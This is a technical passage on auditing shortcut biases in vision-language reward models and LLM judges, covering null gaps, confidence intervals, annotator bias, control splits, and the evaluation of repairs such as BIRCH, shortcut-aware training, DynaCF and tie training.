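More test pairs reduce the sampling error but do not change the null gap. With 100,000 pairs, the models in the label-error example would still have a gap of 22 points, and it would be highly significant. The auditor should therefore test whether the gap exceeds the null gap, since a gap can differ significantly from zero without any shortcut.

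Most of the sampling error usually comes from the smaller group. In the in-distribution test on RLHF-V, suppose the full model is right on half of the proxy's 58 failures and on 90% of the other 342 pairs. Accuracy on the failures then has a standard error of 6.6 points, and the standard error of the 40-point gap is barely larger:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 342 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 58) = 6.8 points

so the 95% interval runs from about 27 to 53. This excludes a null gap of 22 points but not one of 27. Halving the interval would take about four times as many failures, and adding only pairs that the proxy gets right would hardly help.

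The formula is unreliable for very small groups. An exact binomial interval for the two correct answers in POVID's in-distribution failure group runs from 16% to 100%, so the true SFD could be above 80 even though the measured value is zero.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. VLFeedback's test set has 1,000 instructions with four responses each, which can form up to six pairs per instruction. If a model's results on two pairs from the same instruction have a correlation of 0.2, an accuracy based on all six pairs has a standard error 1.4 times as large as the formula gives. Resampling whole prompts avoids this problem:

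1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test set, and keep all the pairs that belong to each one.
2. Sort the drawn pairs by the proxy's recorded verdicts and calculate the full model's gap.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the gaps.

Xu and Gao (2026) calculated their intervals this way in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, which studies judges that read the log of an AI agent's failed run and identify the step that caused the failure. When resampling, they kept all the logs from each task together. To compare two methods, they scored both on the same resample. The same approach is right for comparing a gap with a control.

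Zou and colleagues instead drew 160 subsamples, keeping 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each group, and reported how much the gap varied. That variation is not a confidence interval, because the subsamples overlap heavily and those that keep 100% of both groups are identical to the full set. If the draws were without replacement, the standard deviation of the gap across subsamples would be only about 78% of its standard error. For GPT-4o the discrepancy hardly matters, because with 7,756 pairs the standard error of its informativeness gap is about one point.

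An auditor who tests many features also has to allow for gaps that arise by chance. With 20 unrelated features, at least one gap is likely to be more than two standard errors from its null value. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) tested 28,000 words for an association with the label in a language-inference dataset, using a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 features and a 5% level, this correction raises the threshold from about two standard errors to three.

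### When the annotators have the same bias

All of these calculations treat label errors as random, but annotators can have their own preferences. Zou and colleagues define the annotators as unbiased, reasoning that a human who agrees with every label has 100% accuracy in both groups and therefore an informativeness gap of zero. This definition makes any preference the annotators have part of the standard, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge in their closing remarks that annotators are biased.

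In an invented example of 1,000 pairs, the longer response is better in 500 and the shorter one is better in the other 500. Annotators always choose the longer response when it is better, but they also choose it by mistake in 150 of the other pairs, so they choose it in 650 pairs overall. The most biased of the three models in the table prefers the longer response in the same 150 pairs as the annotators and in 100 more.

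| Model | Accuracy against the labels | Length gap by the labels | Length gap by true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges quality perfectly | 85% | −23 | 0 |
| Copies the annotators | 100% | 0 | 30 |
| Favours length more than they do | 90% | 29 | 50 |

The perfect model looks biased against long responses because 150 of the 650 pairs in its consistent group have the wrong label. It also has the lowest overall accuracy. A gap of zero means only that the model is as biased as the annotators. Even the largest measured gap is smaller than the true gap.

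Gardner and colleagues explain why a larger dataset doesn't fix this. In their model of biased data collection, a person draws examples from an unbiased source but, with probability r, rejects any example in which a feature appears with an unexpected label. Of the remaining examples that contain the feature, a share of 1 / (2 − r) have the expected label. This share is 50% when r = 0 and 65.5% when r is about 0.47. In the Skywork data, annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time. If lists had no effect on quality, a moderate bias would be enough to produce that imbalance. Collecting more data in the same way would make the estimate of this rate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 50%.

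Adding annotators helps when their biases are unrelated and tend to cancel out, but helps much less when everyone follows the same instructions. In the study by Zou and colleagues, annotators and judges used the same criteria, which reward depth and detail. Ten more annotators using those criteria would probably also prefer fuller answers.

Some questions need a long answer, and people may reasonably prefer a list of steps. This makes the standard that Gardner and colleagues propose for tests of language understanding too strict for reward models. They argue that any single feature that predicts the label is spurious, even the word "amazing" in a film review. To separate a legitimate preference from a bias, an auditor can ask raters which response in each pair is accurate and which they prefer, then calculate the gap with each set of labels. If the gap is much larger with the accuracy labels,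 the preference labels were probably hiding part of the bias.

### Small gaps that hide a shortcut

SFD detects only cues that the proxy has learned. A proxy that guesses at random gives an SFD of about zero for any reward model, however biased. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, warn that when a model given only part of the input fails, this shows only that the model did not find a pattern. They cite SWAG, a multiple-choice benchmark whose makers chose incorrect options that fooled a group of simple classifiers. BERT, a stronger model given the full input, then solved it easily.

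Some cues can't be detected from any one part of the input. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that only the two words together revealed the label. A model given both sentences could reach perfect accuracy without understanding either, but the code words didn't help a model given only one sentence.

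They found a milder version in the original data. A BERT model given only the hypothesis classified 70.1% of the examples correctly. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one example, the premise described a boy smiling at a camera, and the hypothesis was that he was crying. The word "camera" is not evidence of whether anyone is crying, but the most similar training examples with that word were contradictions, and the model answered correctly.

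The same could happen in a vision-language reward model. Suppose annotators preferred the longer response for charts and the shorter one for photographs, and the data contained equal numbers of each. If the questions don't reveal the type of image, length is useless to a text-only proxy. The full model could tell charts from photographs and rank every pair correctly by length, without checking any claim against the image. Its SFD would be zero, and its image reliance score would be high because it needs the image to choose between the two length rules. A separate length split for each type of image would reveal the problem.

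Two cues can also cancel each other out. Suppose a reward model adds 0.6 to the score of the longer response and subtracts 0.6 for a list. If the longer response in each test pair is the only one with a list, the test will show no length gap. The test set contains no long answers without lists, but best-of-n selection could still favour them. Biases can also cancel across domains, for example when a model favours long answers in chat and short ones in maths. An auditor should therefore calculate the gap within each domain and look for pairs in which the suspected features do not occur together.

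A model that does poorly in both groups can also have a small gap, as in the earlier example with accuracies of 55% and 50%. Accuracy on the failure group alone can also be misleading. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a rule that always blamed the last step of an agent's log. On 168 logs from a video agent, GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 errors that the rule missed (60%). But it missed 39 errors that the rule found, so its overall accuracy was 7.1 points lower. They recommend reporting both numbers, because the difference in accuracy between two methods is the share of cases that only the first gets right minus the share that only the second gets right.

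A nearly perfect cue causes the opposite problem, since it leaves too few failures to examine as a group. In one set of 311 logs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step, an accident of how the benchmark's makers had inserted the errors. A rule that picked the last step with reasoning was wrong on one log. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small language models on the labels for these logs, and the resulting judges scored between 99.7% and 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the faulty step, the judges lost between 31 and 99 points. Before fine-tuning, the larger model had lost only 4.5 points from the same change.

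Even then, the judges switched to the new last step in at most 8.4% of the cases where their answer had matched the old cue. An auditor who checked only whether the answers followed the cue would have missed the judges' dependence on it, which was obvious from the drop in accuracy. The equivalent test of a reward model is to remove or reverse the cue in the responses and measure both accuracy and which response wins.

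### Control splits and other remedies

A control split is the best way to estimate the null gap. The auditor uses images to train a second model on the same preference pairs, sorts the test pairs by whether this control model ranks them correctly, and calculates the audited model's gap between the two groups. Mislabelled and difficult pairs also tend to fall into the control's failure group, so they raise both gaps.

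The control should be about as accurate as the text-only proxy on the test set. In the label-error example, replacing the 80% proxy with one that is right about quality 90% of the time would raise the null gap from 22 points to 39. A model with images will often be more accurate than the proxy, so the auditor may have to train it on fewer pairs. Adding random mistakes to its verdicts would also lower its accuracy, but it would make the control gap too small because those mistakes would be unrelated to difficulty.

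If the SFD is 40 points and the control gap is 25, the text-only proxy accounts for 15 points more than an equally accurate model with images does. The auditor should calculate both gaps on each resample to get an interval for that difference. A small difference doesn't show that the reward model avoids the shortcut, because the control may have learned the same shortcut from the same data. A control trained on a different dataset is less likely to share it, but differences in the data could then affect the comparison. Li and colleagues report no control split, so it is unclear how much of their 39.5 points is due to the text.

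Two equally accurate methods can fail on different examples. On a benchmark of 163 failed agent runs, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 and a word-counting classifier that read one turn at a time were each right on 82, but both were right on only 36. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 43.9% where the classifier succeeded and 56.8% where it failed, a gap of −13 points with a standard error of about 8. If the same runs had been hard for both methods, the gap would have been positive. These methods differ far more than a reward model and its text-only twin do, so a control should match the proxy as closely as possible in everything except the input under test.

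#### Seeds and architectures

The intervals above leave out the randomness of training. If the auditor trains three full models and three proxies with different random seeds, there are nine gaps to compare, and a result that depends on one pair of models will stand out. Different architectures are also worth testing. Xu and Gao trained each of their fine-tuned judges with two seeds, and after the added reasoning, the losses differed far more between models than between seeds. The 1.5-billion-parameter judges lost 97.7 and 99.0 points, while the 8-billion-parameter ones lost 35.7 and 30.9.

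#### Relabelling the failure group

Label errors are concentrated in the failure group, so checking that group finds the most errors for the least work. In the label-error example, careful relabelling of its 260 pairs would change 80 labels, and those pairs would move to the success group. The full model's accuracy would then be 90% in the failure group and 88% in the success group, so the gap would go from 22 points to −2. The gap would be slightly negative because the success group still contains 20 wrong labels. The auditor should therefore relabel a random sample of that group as well, and mix the two groups so that the raters don't know which one a pair came from. The raters should see the image but not either model's verdict.

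If the gap hardly changes after relabelling, label errors were not the cause. This doesn't rule out a bias that the new raters share with the old ones.

#### Matching on difficulty

In the difficulty example, the gap disappears if the auditor calculates it separately for easy and hard pairs, since the full model's accuracy on each kind is the same whether or not the proxy succeeds. With real data, the auditor needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on either model, such as how often people who have seen the image agree on the better response. The average accuracy of other reward models is easier to obtain, but if those models share the shortcut, they will fail on the shortcut-breaking pairs, which will then count as hard. Matching on that measure would remove the effect the auditor is trying to find.

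#### Editing the cue

According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Srikanth and Rudinger asked in 2022 whether models given the full input use the correlations that partial-input models find, and proposed testing this with counterfactuals. Someone auditing a reward model can apply the rewriting methods described earlier to a cue that appears often in the failure group. The edited pair has the same question and image as the original, so a change in the ranking is hard to attribute to difficulty.

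## Checking whether a repair worked

After a developer retrains a reward model or changes how a judge reaches its verdicts, the auditor repeats the earlier measurements on the new version. A smaller accuracy gap does not by itself show that the repair worked, because the gap also shrinks when a model gets worse on the shortcut-consistent pairs. The auditor therefore needs the accuracy on each group of pairs, before and after the repair.

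### Two repairs of one judge

Zou and colleagues tried two ways to reduce informativeness bias, a judge's tendency to pick the fuller answer even when it conflicts with the image. In the simpler one, the judge first answers the question itself and then compares the two candidate answers with its own. Its answer puts the relevant part of the image into words, which should make errors in the candidates easier to spot.

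The other method, BIRCH (Balanced Informativeness and CoRrectness with a Truthful AnCHor), builds the reference from the candidates. The judge checks each candidate against the image, correcting claims that the image contradicts and removing claims that it does not support. The judge then merges the corrected versions into one reference and compares the original candidates with this reference. In one example, a candidate identified an aircraft as a Boeing 747. In the reference, the judge called it a commercial airliner and noted that the image could not confirm the aircraft model.

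The table gives GPT-4o's results on MLLM-as-a-Judge, in percent for the accuracies and percentage points for the gaps.

| Method | All pairs | More informative answer chosen | Less informative answer chosen | Informativeness gap | Length gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Self-written reference | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 | 48.9 | 16.9 |
| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 20.3 |

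The self-written reference cut the informativeness gap by 10.1 points, but 4.6 of those points came from lower accuracy on the consistent pairs. Those pairs make up 68% of the benchmark, so overall accuracy fell. If accuracy in each group had changed by the same amount on a test set with at least 46% breaking pairs, overall accuracy would have risen slightly. BIRCH raised accuracy in both groups. The self-written reference was the only method that lowered accuracy, yet an auditor who compared the methods by their length gaps alone would have preferred it.

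Zou and colleagues attribute the drop to omissions in the self-written reference. A judge may treat an accurate detail as unsupported because its own answer didn't mention it. In one case, GPT-4o rejected an answer for correctly describing the position of a "No Stop" sign. BIRCH's reference covers the claims in both candidates, so judges using it should make this mistake less often.

The switching model from the discussion of informativeness suggests a further reason. It assumes that the judge follows the cue on a share s of pairs and is right with probability q on the rest. With the self-written reference, s falls from 0.59 to 0.49, but q hardly changes (0.64 to 0.62). Humans chose the more informative answer in 68% of pairs, so on this benchmark following the cue is slightly more accurate than GPT-4o's own judgement. Following it less often therefore lowers accuracy unless that judgement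 improves. With BIRCH, s falls to 0.45 and q rises to 0.82.

If the judge instead adds content and informativeness together, BIRCH raises the weight of content from 0.36 to 1.01 and lowers the weight of informativeness only from 1.39 to 1.20. Under either model of the judge, much of BIRCH's benefit comes from better fact-checking, which the accuracy gap measures poorly. For Phi-4-multimodal, BIRCH raised accuracy from 68.6% to 71.9% on the consistent pairs and from 39.1% to 44.4% on the breaking pairs. Because both rose, the gap shrank by only 2.0 points.

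BIRCH improved all eight judges on both benchmarks, by about 2.6 to 9.8 points. It needs one additional pass and roughly doubled the time per pair for LLaVA-OneVision, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds. The extra computation alone does not explain these gains. Zou and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge first captions the image, which takes an additional pass as well, and GPT-4o's accuracy with that version was 65.8%.

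GPT-4o with BIRCH is still right on fewer than half of the breaking pairs. Sometimes the reference is wrong, as when it kept a figure of 5.2 million that should have been 5,200 million. In another case the reference was accurate, but the judge still chose the more informative answer. To repeat the image reliance test on BIRCH, an auditor has to remove the image from both the reference step and the final comparison. If the image is missing only from the final comparison, the judge can still read about it in the reference, and its accuracy may hardly change.

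### When accuracy on consistent pairs should fall

Requiring a repair to raise both accuracies would be too strict. In the first section's invented example, the model that scored content plus length was right on 85% of the consistent pairs, and the one that judged content alone was right on 70%. Removing the length bias completely, without changing the model's ability to judge content, would therefore lower accuracy on these pairs by 15 points, because length had been helping the model get them right.

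Accuracy can drop after a repair because the model lost the shortcut or because the repair damaged it in other ways. To distinguish these, the auditor can test the model on pairs in which both responses have about the same amount of the feature behind the shortcut. The shortcut doesn't help on those pairs, so accuracy there should hold steady or rise if the repair removed only the shortcut. For style, the auditor can use the normal comparisons in RM-Bench. For a text-only shortcut, the auditor can use pairs that the text-only proxy scores as nearly tied.

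### Shortcut-aware training

Li and colleagues repair the reward model by changing how much each preference pair counts in training. They train two copies of the same starting model side by side. The full branch receives the images, and the text-only branch receives the same pairs without them. Each branch has its own Bradley-Terry loss on every pair, and the pair's weight in training the full branch is

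weight = L_text / (L_full + L_text)

Suppose that, on one pair, the text-only branch gives the chosen response a 41% probability of winning (a loss of 0.9) and the full branch gives it 74% (a loss of 0.3). The weight is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If the losses were swapped, it would be 0.25. Training then minimises the average of weight × L_full for the full branch. It treats each weight as a fixed number when updating the model, so it cannot reduce the loss by altering the weights. After training, the developer discards the text-only branch, so the repaired model needs no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

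In a hypothetical dataset, a textual cue favours the chosen response in 80% of pairs, and the text-only branch has learned to give the response the cue favours a probability of 0.8. Its loss is 0.22 where the cue is right and 1.61 where it is wrong. If the full branch still scores both responses equally, its loss is 0.69 on every pair, and the weights are 0.24 for pairs where the cue is right and 0.70 for pairs where it is wrong. In the weighted data, the cue is right only 58% of the time, so learning it lowers the full branch's loss much less.

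The effect weakens if the full branch also learns the cue. Once both branches have the same loss on a pair, the weight is 0.5 whether the pair is easy or hard, and the cue is again right in 80% of the weighted data. Li and colleagues describe a low weight as a sign that the text-only branch can easily rank the pair, but the weight depends on how the two branches' losses compare. They also interpret the weight in information-theoretic terms as approximately 1 / (2 − ρ), where the image removes a share ρ of the uncertainty that the text leaves. The weight is then 0.5 if the image removes none of that uncertainty and 1 if it removes all of it, so a pair that depends entirely on the image counts at most twice as much as one that doesn't need it.

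#### The weight of a mislabelled pair

A text-only model can have a high loss because the image is necessary or because the label is wrong. Li and colleagues do not discuss label errors, but the formula determines what happens to them. The probabilities below are invented. "Pull" is the size of the loss's slope, which equals 1 minus the full branch's probability.

| Pair | Probability of the labelled choice, text-only branch | Same, full branch | Weight | Ordinary pull | Weighted pull |
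|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text cue identifies the better response | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Image needed | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Wrong label, both branches reject it | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Wrong label, full branch has memorised it | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

A wrong label that both branches reject gets a moderate weight of 0.41, because the full branch's loss is also high. The mislabelled pair still has the largest pull in the table, as it did in ordinary training. Its pull falls from three times to 1.6 times that of the pair that needs the image, but rises from 4.5 times to almost six times that of the pair with a text cue.

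The weight rises to 0.82 if the full branch has memorised the wrong label and the text-only branch has not. The losses alone cannot distinguish that pair from one where the image reveals the answer. Training for a single pass over the data, as Li and colleagues did, gives the model less opportunity to memorise labels. A developer who trains for longer could have people check a sample of the highest-weighted pairs, where memorised errors would be concentrated.

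#### Results on the six transfers

Average out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, eliminating about a third of the errors. Average in-distribution accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. A small loss is unsurprising, since the shortcut gives the right answer on most pairs from the dataset it was learned from. The method also raised out-of-distribution accuracy for smaller versions of InternVL2, by 6.4 points with two billion parameters and 6.8 points with four billion.

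SFD is the difference between the full model's accuracy where a text-only proxy succeeds and its accuracy where the proxy fails. SFD decreased in all six transfers, while overall accuracy rose by 10.4 points. If the proxy succeeded and failed on the same examples before and after the repair, accuracy where it fails must have risen by more than 10.4 points on average. Accuracy where it succeeds could have risen or fallen, so an audit should report it separately.

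The gain is especially impressive for POVID-like data, because the method can only emphasise pairs already in the dataset. If text predicts 99.5% of POVID's training labels, as it does in the test set, the text cue fails on only about 80 of the 16,000 training pairs. Much of the method's effect on such data probably comes early in training, before the text-only branch has learned the cue.

#### An independent test

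The lower SFD is weaker evidence than it appears, because the text-only branch that weights the training examples has the same initial parameters, data and loss as the proxy that sorts the test pairs. The method trains the full model to do well where this kind of text-only model does badly, and SFD measures how well it does there. A textual shortcut that the text-only model fails to learn would affect neither the example weights nor SFD.

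The rise in out-of-distribution accuracy is better evidence, because the labels in the other datasets were not used to set the weights. An auditor can also test the repaired model with methods that do not involve the training proxy. The most direct method is to swap the image so that the other response becomes correct. Sorting the pairs with a proxy built from an unrelated model would show whether the improvement extends to cues that the first proxy missed, and splitting the pairs by length would check that single cue.

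A control run can show whether it matters which pairs get which weights. The developer saves the weights from a normal run, shuffles them among the pairs, and retrains. If the model improves just as much with shuffled weights, the gain came from some side effect of uneven weighting and had little to do with text-only shortcuts.

### Other repairs and what they require

Shortcut-aware training requires the developer to know which part of the input contains the shortcut, but not what the shortcut is. Other repairs require different knowledge.

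| Repair | The developer has to know | What changes in training |
|---|---|---|
| Length-bias fitting | The feature is length | A penalty for scores that follow length |
| Counterfactual augmentation | The feature, and that people don't want more of it | New pairs in which only the rejected response has the feature |
| DynaCF | Rules that remove surface features and leave the content alone | Less weight on pairs whose ranking depends on those features |
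| Tie training | An edit that changes the feature and leaves quality equal | New pairs with no preferred response |
| Reweighting by susceptibilities | A benchmark that measures the bias | Weights that push the benchmark losses in a chosen direction |

#### Length-bias fitting

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) allow for a nonlinear relationship between a reward model's score and response length. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict its scores from response length alone. They then continue training the reward model with an added penalty, the absolute correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps so that the small network's predictions keep up with the changing bias. The fitted curves rose almost linearly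 for short responses, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly for very long ones.

In Zhao and colleagues' test pairs, the chosen response was the longer one 58% of the time. The repair, a length penalty, lowered accuracy on those pairs, raised it on the rest and slightly lowered it overall. Zhao and colleagues argue that the model did not lose ability, since the original could gain accuracy on the larger group just by favouring length. The argument is sound in principle, but a damaged model with a new preference for short answers would produce the same pattern. Accuracy on pairs of equal length would help distinguish these explanations. The penalty also applies to useful length as well as padding, so it discourages the model from rewarding longer answers even where they are better.

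#### Counterfactual augmentation

Bharadwaj and colleagues took preference pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. The original chosen response remained the preferred one. They fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to limit the change in the data. Average miscalibration, the share of pairs on which a model disagrees with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench stayed about the same.

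The average hides differences between features. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues explain that the models had not favoured these two features more often than people did, so training against them pushed the models too far the other way. Developers should therefore measure how often people prefer each feature before choosing which ones to penalise.

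The method may also introduce its own shortcut. In every new pair, GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response and leaves the chosen one unchanged, so any trace of rewriting predicts the label. POVID has a similar problem, because its inserted errors left a trace in the rejected responses. The miscalibration test is partly protected from this shortcut because both responses in its pairs are rewrites. Adding pairs in which GPT-4o rewrites the chosen response without adding the feature would make rewriting less predictive of the label.

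#### DynaCF

*DynaCF* uses fixed rules to make versions of each chosen response with neutral formatting, tone and wording, then checks during training how much the reward model's ranking depends on what the rules removed. If the chosen response outscores the rejected one by 1.5 in its original form and by 0.9 in its neutral form, the margin changes by 0.6 and the pair's weight is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A pair gets an additional penalty if the neutral version scores below the rejected response, but no weight falls below 0.1. The model never trains on the neutral versions.

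| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 |

On RM-Bench, hard accuracy rose, easy accuracy stayed the same, and normal accuracy improved, as an auditor would hope. The improvement in normal accuracy suggests that the models also became better at judging content. On RewardBench 2, which was not used to design RM-Bench's styles, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger one 0.1.

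The repair depended on when the weights were calculated. When the researchers calculated them once, before training, the smaller model's hard accuracy was 38.5%, below the 41.3% from ordinary training. They attribute this to the model not yet having formed its shortcuts, so that the measurements identify the wrong pairs. They also report that the repaired models' leads change less when the surface features are removed. This result could be misleading, because a model that shrinks all its scores would show smaller changes even if it relied on the features just as much. Shrinking the scores would not affect the share of rankings that flip.

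#### Tie training

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study training with ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature. Each response counts as the winner half the time, so the average loss on a tie is

−½ [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)]

where m is the score of one response minus the score of the other. The loss is smallest, 0.693, when the model scores the two equally. At m = 2 it is 1.127, and training pushes the scores together. A tie that the model already scores equally has no effect, so Moya and colleagues choose the ties with the largest score differences. Under some assumptions about how the ties vary, they prove that this is the best choice for a selector that has only the scores.

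They tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B with direct preference optimisation on two tasks. In the first, the model recommended one of two hotels, and in the training data irrelevant details such as the building's age were correlated with the better hotel. In the second, the safer response to a prompt usually contained more emojis in the training data. The test data reversed both correlations. With 500 selected ties, accuracy was 92.1% on hotels and 68.4% on emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% with 500 random ties.

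A model that had learned to penalize emojis would also do well on the reversed test, so an auditor should also measure accuracy on data with the original correlation. The larger difficulty is making the ties, where both responses must be equally good. Removing an emoji almost certainly doesn't change a response's quality, but removing verbosity or vagueness from a real answer without changing its quality is much harder, and Moya and colleagues leave that problem open.

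#### Reweighting by susceptibilities

Wang and colleagues, whose Gemma 2 reward models appeared earlier among the RM-Bench results, use a benchmark to define the bias. For each training pair, they calculate a susceptibility, which is an estimate of how the benchmark loss would change if the pair had slightly more weight. They sample many small variations of the trained model's parameters and calculate how the pair's loss and the benchmark loss vary together. If the two tend to rise and fall together, giving the pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss.

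The researchers then solve for weights on the training pairs that should raise the loss on easy comparisons and lower it on hard ones, and retrain the model with those weights. About 5% of the pairs receive a negative weight. For these, the researchers swap the chosen and rejected responses, so the retrained model has learned from several thousand deliberately reversed preferences. The table gives accuracies before and after, averaged over five training runs.

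| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Maths | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
| Overall | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

In chat, easy accuracy fell by 25 points, but normal accuracy held steady and the gap between easy and hard disappeared. The repair seems to have removed the style bias there without making the model worse at picking the better response. In code, it had almost no effect. On harmless prompts that the model should answer, normal accuracy fell by 16.8 points and the bias reversed, leaving hard accuracy 37 points above easy accuracy. The overall row shows neither the success in chat nor the failure on harmless prompts.

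Wang and colleagues traced most of the failure to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the diagnosis with an ablation. In these pairs, the rejected response appears to be a short refusal. The model should learn from them to prefer an answer to a needless refusal, and reweighting against length would weaken that lesson.

The researchers then set a finer target, with separate losses for each domain. Hard accuracy rose by 10.2 points, compared with 14.2 for the simpler target, and overall RM-Bench accuracy improved by 1.7 points. But accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to score the result, so some of the improvement may be specific to RM-Bench. RewardBench 2 is only a partly independent check, because they consulted it when choosing their settings. Such a repair needs a final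 test on data that nobody has used to tune it.

### Best-of-64 selection with repaired models

The repairs above reduce measured bias, but a developer also wants to know whether a repaired reward model leads to better answers when it is used for selection or training. Li and colleagues ran the best-of-64 test from the first section on three benchmarks, using ordinary and repaired reward models. Two of these are LLaVA-Bench, which tests helpfulness, and MMHal-V, a version of a hallucination benchmark in which the judge also receives the image.

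| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, shortcut-aware | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, shortcut-aware | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, shortcut-aware | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

The shortcut-aware model did better in all nine comparisons. The repair also reversed the most worrying result, in which selecting with the ordinary RLHF-V model lowered the MM-Vet score. Selecting with the repaired model raised the score to 44.5, but that is only 1.1 points above no selection, after generating and scoring 64 answers per question. On LLaVA-Bench, the repaired POVID model is only 0.5 points above no selection.

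The choice of training data mattered more than the repair. On MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench, the ordinary model trained on VLFeedback beat the repaired models trained on POVID and RLHF-V. A developer with access to better preference data would probably gain more by switching to it than by repairing a model trained on either of those two datasets, and could then apply the repair as well.

Out-of-distribution accuracy only partly predicted these results. Among the ordinary models, the one trained on VLFeedback had the highest out-of-distribution accuracy, followed by those trained on RLHF-V and POVID, and they rank in the same order on LLaVA-Bench and MMHal-V. But on MM-Vet, the POVID model scored 6.8 points higher than the RLHF-V model, even though its accuracy on preference pairs from other datasets was close to chance.

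GPT-4o scored the answers on all three benchmarks, and it strongly favours informative answers when it judges pairs. If the repaired reward models tend to select fuller answers than the ordinary models do, part of the improvement could reflect this preference. Comparing the length and informativeness of the selected answers would help to rule this out, as would having people rate the answers to a sample of questions on which the two models chose differently.

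Li and colleagues also plotted benchmark scores for smaller values of n and report that the repaired models continued to improve with more candidates and were more robust to overoptimisation. They calculated the score for each n by averaging over every subset of n answers from the same 64. This reduces the noise for small n, but there is only one subset of 64, so the last point on each curve, which matters most for detecting overoptimisation, is the least certain.

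### Benchmark scores and trained policies

A developer will often have to judge a repair by its benchmark scores, because training a policy against every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute. It is uncertain how well those scores predict the trained policy's performance. For RM-Bench, the correlation between the two was 0.55, measured across only four reward models. Even if that estimate is accurate, the scores account for only about 30% of the variation in policy performance (the square of 0.55).

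In RewardBench 2, by contrast, reward models almost 19 points apart on the benchmark led to nearly equal policies. A repair that raises a benchmark score by two or three points, as DynaCF did for the smaller Qwen model, might therefore make no visible difference to a policy. The two studies do not strictly conflict, because RM-Bench's harder pairs test style bias more directly and its researchers measured different outcomes. But neither study justifies assuming that a reward model will work better in use because its benchmark score rose.

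Pairwise accuracy is a weak guide to whether a repair worked, partly because it counts every pair equally, while best-of-n selection depends on which response scores highest. Suppose a reward model ranks 63 of 64 answers perfectly but gives the worst answer the highest score because it contains an unusual cue. Only the 63 pairs that include that answer are wrong, out of 2,016 possible pairs, so the model's accuracy is 96.9%. Best-of-64 selection would still return the worst answer. A repair could remove a common bias and raise accuracy by several points, but leave the model still rewarding a rare cue like this one.

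There is little evidence of how well most of these repairs work in use. Zhao and colleagues report better length-controlled win rates from best-of-8 selection and from policies trained on the repaired model's preferences. Moya and colleagues trained policies directly, but on small controlled tasks. The DynaCF researchers did not test their reward models in policy training, and Bharadwaj and colleagues describe RewardBench as only a coarse measure of downstream usefulness.

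An auditor can collect some of this evidence without running reinforcement learning. The developer's policy generates a large set of answers to typical prompts, and both the old and the repaired reward models score them. For several values of n, the auditor compares the answers that each model scores highest among n samples, counts how often the suspected cue appears in them, and has people rate the answers on which the models disagree. Reading the top answers may also reveal cues the auditor hadn't suspected. Reinforcement learning is still a harder test, because it can lead the policy to write responses that would almost never appear among 64 samples from the original policy.
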